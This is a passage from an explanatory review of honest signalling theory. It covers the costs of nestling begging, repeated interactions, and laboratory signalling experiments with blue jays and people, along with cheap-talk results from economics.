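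The death of a parent should also make begging less honest, since the survivor's later young will be half-siblings of the current brood. But when Bebbington and Kingma tested parental survival alone, across 63 species, they found almost no difference in honesty between species where both parents usually survive to the next year and species where they usually don't. The estimated difference in the correlation used to measure honesty was 0.026, with a standard error of 0.098, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1.

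Pairs that are likely to breed together again tend to have smaller broods. Albatrosses, for example, keep their mates for many years and raise one chick at a time. Their chicks may beg honestly because they have no nestmates, rather than because their later siblings are likely to be full siblings. The evidence that competition affects begging is therefore stronger than the evidence that relatedness does. None of these comparisons tests the hybrid equilibrium's prediction, because that would require data on how parents' responses change with relatedness.

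### What begging costs

Early studies measured how much oxygen chicks consumed while begging and found that begging used little energy. This was awkward for costly signalling, because vigorous stretching and calling had seemed an obvious source of the cost that Godfray's model requires.

Oxygen measurements leave out anaerobic effort and are hard to convert into a chance of survival. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to detect harm from begging by other measures. Chicks made to beg more grew more slowly in some experiments but not in others, sometimes within the same species. Intense begging weakened immune responses in five species.

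In magpies, *Oxidative Stress Mediates Physiological Costs of Begging in Magpie (Pica pica) Nestlings* reports that chicks that begged for longer gained less weight and had a weaker immune response. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* describes an experiment on 24 southern shrike chicks from eight nests, in which the gains from extra begging did not make up for the harm to the chicks' immune systems. This comparison is close to what the game requires, because harm deters exaggeration only if it is larger than the gain.

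Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suspected that stress might explain some of the earlier results. To make chicks beg for longer, researchers had usually stimulated them more than the controls, and stress hormones can suppress immunity. They therefore took pairs of starling chicks from 29 nests, carried both chicks to every feeding session, and played them the same calls. One chick received food as soon as it gaped, while the other had to beg for an extra 30 seconds in each trial. Over two days of hourly sessions, both ate the same amount. Extra begging had no significant effect on any of the 14 physiological markers, which covered growth, immunity, oxidative stress and a stress hormone.

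The result also matters for newer models in which the cost of deviating keeps signals honest. Both chicks were on the same diet, so the longer display resembles an exaggerated request, and its cost resembles that deviation cost. If exaggeration does no physical harm, these models, like the handicap principle, need another source of cost. The result is easier to reconcile with cost-free pooled signals, a hybrid with low-cost requests, or families in which a full chick has little to gain from more food. *Begging behavior as an honest signal of need and parent–offspring association*, which concerns young roseate terns that have left the nest, raises this last possibility, which corresponds to a *b* smaller than *kd* in the Sidney game.

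But two days may be too short. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* reports that house sparrow chicks made to beg more for five days used more energy overall. An experiment with 29 pairs could also miss a small effect. And no one knows how large an effect on growth or immunity would correspond to the drop in survival that the models require.

Loud begging may also put chicks at risk by leading predators to the nest. A predator that finds one chick finds its siblings too, so a chick in a noisy brood is hardly safer if it calls less. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues say it is unclear what role such shared risks play in keeping begging honest. An only chick has more to gain from calling less, because it makes nearly all the noise.

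A precise measurement of the cost of begging would not settle which model is right. Számadó and colleagues call such a measurement meaningless unless researchers also know how the cost depends on the chick's condition. If it does depend on condition, they argue, researchers must compare it with both the parent's loss and the chick's gain from the food. The most useful experiment would make hungry and full chicks beg equally hard and test whether the full ones incur a greater cost. This must be true if each level of need is to have its own signal at almost no cost.

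### Honesty between individuals that keep meeting

When the same individuals meet repeatedly, the costs that keep signals honest need not come from the signals themselves. In *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, Silk, Kaldor and Boyd used a game-theory model to show that low-cost honest signals can evolve between individuals with conflicting interests if they interact often enough. Earlier work had shown that low-cost signals could be stable when both sides had a strong interest in coordinating, but this model did not require that interest.

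Suppose, in the running example, that requests are free, relatedness is one half, half of all signallers are needy, and a donor that catches a signaller lying never answers it again. A healthy signaller gains 0.1 from its first lie. In each later encounter it averages 0.85 instead of the 1.25 it would get if the donor still trusted it, a loss of 0.4. Lying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another encounter is below one in five.

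Silk, Kaldor and Boyd use female rhesus macaques, which live in groups whose members meet repeatedly, as their field example. Observations by Silk and her colleagues indicate that the females use honest, low-cost calls to ease interactions in which their interests conflict. The calls are not requests for food from a relative, so they are evidence for the general mechanism and not for the Sidney game in particular.

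Nestlings also deal with the same parents many times. A starling chick is fed about once an hour and stays in the nest for three weeks, which gives a parent time to stop trusting a chick that begs when full. But the parent would have to discover that the chick had been full and remember which chick it was. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido note that biologists know little about whether parents can tell individual calls apart in a noisy brood.

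## Laboratory tests with people and captive birds

Biologists can't easily find out what a parent in a noisy nest knows about each chick. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each player knows, how much the resource is worth and what a signal costs. The experimenter can therefore change how much the players' interests overlap without changing the cost of a signal, or the reverse. However, players have only a limited number of rounds to learn the game, and people also bring habits from outside it, including a dislike of lying.

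### Captive blue jays

In *Why not lie?* (2014), Polnaszek and Stephens tested whether costs keep signals honest by having pairs of blue jays play a signalling game. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's summary, honesty persisted only when signals were costly.

Maynard Smith's game predicts this for players whose interests partly conflict, but at low signal costs it can also have a hybrid equilibrium, in which requests remain partly informative. If the jays' honesty disappeared completely, they did not reach a hybrid equilibrium, perhaps because their payoffs didn't allow one or because they had too little time to find it.

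Comparing high and low costs also doesn't show whether honest birds have to bear a cost, or only dishonest ones. In *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) wrote that costs can be necessary for honesty but not in all circumstances, a more moderate position than the handicap principle. They tried to reconcile the principle's advocates and critics, whose disagreement they traced partly to terminology.

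The jays are also useful because they presumably have no moral objection to deceiving each other, so an experimenter doesn't have to wonder whether conscience kept them honest.

Captive jays have also played only the receiver's part. In *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, McLinn and Stephens had individual birds choose between two options in a feeding problem. They varied how uncertain the right choice was, the signal's reliability and its cost, and concluded that the three interact to determine a signal's value.

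Whether a bird benefits from following a signal depends on how reliable the signal is and how uncertain the bird would be without it. Suppose a signal is right 80% of the time. If two options are equally likely to be right, a bird that follows the signal raises its success from 50% to 80%. If one option is right 90% of the time, the bird does better to ignore the signal and always choose that option. Likewise, a request in the Sidney game can be fairly reliable and still be useless to a donor that would make the same choice without it.

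### Separating the cost of truth from the cost of lying

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) set the costs of true and false signals separately in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. They tested 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest in 12 sessions of 12, 16 or 20 people. Each group played three of nine versions of a game, for 20 rounds each.

In every round, half the players were signallers and half were receivers. Half the signallers were "high-quality" and half "low-quality", and only the signaller knew its type. Each signaller sent one of two signals, and a receiver then decided whether to give it a resource worth 1,200 Hungarian forints. The receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving to a high-quality signaller or refusing a low-quality one, and nothing for a wrong decision. Roles and partners changed every round, and players learned the signaller's type after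 each decision. At the end, each student received 1,000 forints plus the earnings from one round chosen at random.

A high-quality signaller corresponds to a needy one in the Sidney game, because each is the type the receiver wants to help. Számadó and colleagues distinguish high-intensity signals from low-intensity ones, or strong and weak for short. The students saw only arbitrary characters, such as a circle or a pair of brackets, and the price of each.

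The table gives those prices in forints. A negative price is a payment to the signaller. The strong signal cost a high-quality signaller *x*, which was −100, 0 or 100.

| Version | Low-quality, weak signal | Low-quality, strong signal | High-quality, weak signal | High-quality, strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 0 | 0 | *x* | *x* |
| Same trade-off for both types | 0 | 1,500 | *x* − 1,500 | *x* |
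| Trade-off depends on type | 0 | 1,500 | *x* − 200 | *x* |

The three rows and three values of *x* make nine versions. In the bottom row, switching from the weak signal to the strong one costs a low-quality signaller 1,500 forints, more than the resource is worth, but costs a high-quality signaller only 200. Signalling theory therefore predicts honesty there whatever the value of *x*. In the middle row, the strong signal costs both types 1,500 more than the weak one, so neither should send it. In the top row, the two signals cost the same, so a low-quality signaller can copy a high-quality one at no extra cost. The handicap principle, as Számadó and colleagues interpreted it, instead predicts honesty whenever *x* is positive.

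A player choosing at random would score 50% in every column of the results:

| Versions | Honest signals | Receivers that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = −100 | 59.4% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| *x* = 0 | 57.0% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| *x* = 100 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 51.5% |
| No trade-off | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Same trade-off | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Trade-off depends on type | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

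Results differed significantly among the three kinds of trade-off but not among the three values of *x*. Receivers did better than guessing only when the trade-off depended on the signaller's type. In that condition, honesty also increased over the rounds. By the end, about 65% of high-quality signallers were sending the strong signal and more than 90% of low-quality ones were sending the weak one.

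Számadó and colleagues count this as evidence against the handicap principle because signals became honest even when the honest signaller made a profit on them. The result counts against the idea that an honest signaller must end up poorer. But changing *x* changes the price of a high-quality signaller's two signals by the same amount, so it gives the signaller no reason to switch between them. In the Sidney game, the cost of a request is what the signaller loses compared with staying silent. Measured that way, the honest signal cost 200 forints in all three versions in the bottom row. When *x* was −100, for example, a high-quality signaller received 100 forints for the strong signal but would have received 300 for the weak one.

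The experiment therefore confirms that a payment that doesn't depend on the choice of signal has no effect on honesty. It doesn't test a signal that is free in Maynard Smith's sense. For that, both signals would have to cost a high-quality signaller the same amount, while a false signal still cost a low-quality signaller more than 1,200.

### Too little honesty and too much

Even under the most favourable costs, the students were less honest than the theory predicts. Under these costs, receivers gave the resource in response to 80.4% of strong signals and 36.3% of weak ones. Sending the strong signal therefore raised the chance of getting 1,200 forints by 44 percentage points. That increase was worth about 529 forints on average, while the strong signal cost a high-quality signaller only 200. Yet about a third of high-quality signallers still sent the weak signal in the last rounds.

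Receivers also trusted the signals less than they should have. If they had always given when the signal was strong and refused when it was weak, 71% of their decisions would have been right and they would have earned an average of about 852 forints a round. They were actually right 58% of the time and earned an average of about 697 forints.

When both types faced the same trade-off, signallers made the opposite error. Judging from the reported percentages, about one in seven high-quality signallers sent the strong signal, compared with about 3% of low-quality ones. Given how receivers responded, the strong signal earned an extra 331 forints on average but cost an extra 1,500, so the high-quality students who sent it gave up more than 1,100 forints on average to be recognised.

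Számadó and colleagues suggest that alternating between roles may have encouraged honesty, because a student who benefits from honest signals as a receiver has a reason to support them as a signaller. This makes sense when the two signals cost the same. If receivers would otherwise give half of the time, an honest convention would raise their average from 600 forints to 1,200 and cost signallers nothing on average. The explanation makes less sense when the strong signal costs 1,500 forints more. Half of signallers would have to pay the extra amount, an average of 750 per signaller, while receivers would gain an average of 600, so even a student who took every role equally often would lose money.

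They also consider a general tendency to tell the truth as an explanation, though mistakes and experimentation are at least as likely. A circle or a pair of brackets has no meaning until the players give it one, so sending the "wrong" character is hardly a lie. Mistakes and experimentation would push behaviour towards an even split in every version of the game, producing too little honesty where theory predicts complete honesty and a little too much where it predicts none.

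When the two signals cost the same, some groups seem to have begun to give them meanings. High-quality signallers favoured one character in half of the groups and the other in the rest. To measure these local conventions, Számadó and colleagues relabelled whichever character high-quality signallers used more in a group as its strong signal. This relabelling would produce some difference between signaller types even if everyone had chosen at random. The receivers' behaviour is better evidence because the relabelling did not depend on it. Receivers refused the weak signal more often than the strong one, and the gap widened as they played, but their decisions were still correct no more often than expected by chance.

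The conflict of interest, rather than the arbitrary characters, probably caused the difficulty. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had people play Lewis's signalling game, in which sender and receiver want the same outcome and neither gains by misleading the other. The signals had no meaning at first, but small groups quickly developed conventions about what they meant.

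### Signals too cheap for full honesty

The Budapest experiment had versions in which full honesty was stable and versions in which signals should have carried no information. Rubin and colleagues tested the case between them, where signalling has a cost, but one too small to remove the incentive to lie. Theory predicts a hybrid equilibrium in this case, with some dishonest signals and some refusals. They compared this game with a control in which the players' interests were aligned, making fully informative communication possible. As they had predicted, partly informative communication developed in the game with conflicting interests.

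*Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, addresses a question in the philosophy of language. The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation is cooperative, with speakers trying to make themselves understood and listeners assuming that they are. Rubin and colleagues point out that the interests of speakers and listeners often diverge, and conclude that people can learn to communicate without Grice's assumption.

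It is harder to say that these people had reached the hybrid equilibrium in particular. The students in Budapest also communicated only partly, in versions of the game where full honesty was an equilibrium and no hybrid was needed to explain their behaviour. A mixture of truth and lies could come from players who are still learning or who make mistakes, or from a group in which only some people dislike lying.

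Changing the signal cost would give a sharper test. In a hybrid equilibrium, raising the cost should make donors respond to requests more often but leave the share of liars unchanged. If players instead decided whether to lie by comparing the signal cost with what a lie usually earned, raising it should reduce lying at first, before donors had adjusted. The test would therefore need enough rounds for both sides' behavior to settle.

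People do respond to signal costs in other settings. In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, the signals were movements, and a sender's movements influenced how the receiver controlled their own. The model predicted equilibria with and without signalling, and participants showed both. They signalled less when signalling cost more and when the receiver was less uncertain to begin with. The effect of uncertainty is consistent with McLinn and Stephens's experiment with jays, since a receiver that already knows what to do has little use for a signal.

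### Free messages and diverging interests

Economists have studied the same problem by making messages free to send and varying how far sender and receiver agree. Most of these experiments follow Crawford and Sobel's model, in which only the sender sees a number and wants the receiver's action to exceed it by a fixed amount. Increasing that amount widens the disagreement.

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji tested Crawford and Sobel's model with human subjects in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (1995), as did Cai and Wang in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). Both studies found that messages conveyed less as interests diverged, as the model predicts. But Cai and Wang also found that senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in even the most informative equilibrium. Economists call this overcommunication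 and regularly find it in experiments.

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) gave senders a choice between free messages and costly ones. A sender could talk, burn some of its own money to show that it was serious, or do both. Many equilibria exist in this game, and theory alone doesn't determine which of them people will play. In practice, senders preferred free messages. Only when interests diverged further did free talk tend to break down, and senders with high values then began to burn money to make their messages more believable.

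This change is the closest match in these experiments to the Sidney game's shift from free requests to costly ones as relatedness falls. It happened within one experiment, with the same two kinds of signal available throughout. But there was no fixed level of disagreement at which senders had to start burning money, since the theory permits several outcomes at each level.

In most experiments of this kind, senders can only pick a number, which might encourage them to exaggerate when they otherwise wouldn't. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a test of this in which senders could write text. They still exaggerated, and they still revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. Text made the outcomes more efficient, although senders gained more from it than receivers did.

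Free messages can work better than costly ones. *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap* compares three versions of a game, with no messages, free messages and costly messages. One type of player wants to coordinate with others of its type, while another type gains by imitating it. In theory, the players who want to coordinate should do best with costly messages, because the cost deters imitators. In the experiment they did best with free messages, and earned more than they would in any equilibrium of that version. About half of the potential imitators did not imitate, apparently because they were reluctant to make a promise they would break.

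This much reluctance to lie could be enough to support free requests in the Sidney game, depending on how many signallers are needy. In the running example, with a relatedness of one half and half of all signallers needy, a donor is willing to answer requests only if fewer than 40% of healthy signallers lie. If half of the healthy signallers always lie and the other half never do, the donor should ignore every request. If 60% of signallers are needy, the donor can tolerate lies from up to 60% of the healthy ones, so the same reluctance is enough.

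### Why people reveal more than predicted

One explanation for overcommunication is that people dislike lying. This dislike penalizes lies but not honest signals, much like the punishment that keeps sparrows' throat patches honest. In the running example, a dislike of lying worth more than 0.1 would keep a healthy full sibling honest. De Haan and colleagues found that a model of lying aversion by the economist Navin Kartik fitted their data best.

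Limited strategic reasoning can produce the same pattern among people who have no objection to lying. Suppose the number is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver's action to be 2 higher than the number.

1. A sender who expects the receiver to believe everything adds 2. It reports 1 as 3, 3 as 5 and 5 as 7. It reports both 7 and 9 as 9, because the scale goes no higher.
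2. A receiver who expects this subtracts 2. The reports 3, 5 and 7 still reveal the number exactly, and only 7 and 9 share a report.
3. A sender who expects the receiver to subtract 2 adds 4. It reports 1 as 5 and 3 as 7, and everything else as 9.

In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver can tell only whether the number is 1. A sender who stops at the first step reveals three of the five numbers exactly, and one who stops at the third step reveals two. Both senders exaggerate and overcommunicate, as people repeatedly do in the experiments. Cai and Wang explained their results along these lines, and also considered a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoff more.

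Dice experiments can separate a tendency to tell the truth from a failure to think far enough ahead. In the usual version, a person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The person doesn't have to guess what a receiver will believe, so a failure to think ahead can't explain a low report. Számadó and colleagues cite this research as evidence of a general tendency to tell the truth, and add that its strength varies from person to person.

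This shows that lying aversion exists, but not that it accounts for all overcommunication. Lying aversion in senders gives receivers a reason to trust messages only as far as they are reliable. It can't explain why some receivers trust them more than that, but limited reasoning can. Lying aversion also explains little about the Budapest students, whose signals had no literal meaning, and limited reasoning doesn't explain the dice results at all.

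### How close the experiments come to the Sidney game

The Budapest game resembles the Sidney game from the receiver's point of view. One player knows its own condition, and the other holds an indivisible resource and wants to give it to only one type of signaller. But the receiver wants this because the experimenter pays it for correct decisions, not because it has a share in the signaller's success, and the signaller has no stake in the receiver's earnings. Both types of signaller gain the same 1,200 forints from the resource but differ in what a signal costs them, the reverse of Maynard Smith's game.

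Crawford and Sobel's game also varies how much the players agree, but its sender wants to exaggerate by the same amount whatever it has seen. In the Sidney game, the wish to exaggerate shrinks as need grows. An experiment with free messages and a fixed disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how much relatives would reveal.

An experimenter could create partial common interest directly by paying each player a share of the other's earnings. Suppose that each unit of payoff in the running example is worth 10 euros and that requests are free. A healthy signaller whose lie succeeds gains 1 euro if the share is one half, but loses 20 cents if it is 0.8. The theory predicts that free requests will be honest only with the larger share, though a loss of 20 cents might be too small for players to learn not to lie.

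People may also care about a partner's earnings without being paid to. If each player already values the other's total pay at a fraction *v* of its own, and the experimenter adds a share *s*, the effective stake is

(*s* + *v*)/(1 + *sv*).

This has the same form as the earlier formula for agents with both a stake and a correlation. With *s* at one half and *v* at 0.2, the effective stake is about 0.64, and the lie is worth 45 cents instead of 1 euro. With both at one half, the effective stake is 0.8, so a free request can be honest even though the payments alone would make lying profitable. An experimenter who ignored *v* would record this honesty as overcommunication and might attribute it to conscience or poor reasoning.

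Using real brothers would make *v* larger but no easier to know, because their relatedness doesn't determine how much either values the other's money. They could also pool their winnings after the session, which would give them identical interests whatever payoffs the experimenter had set.
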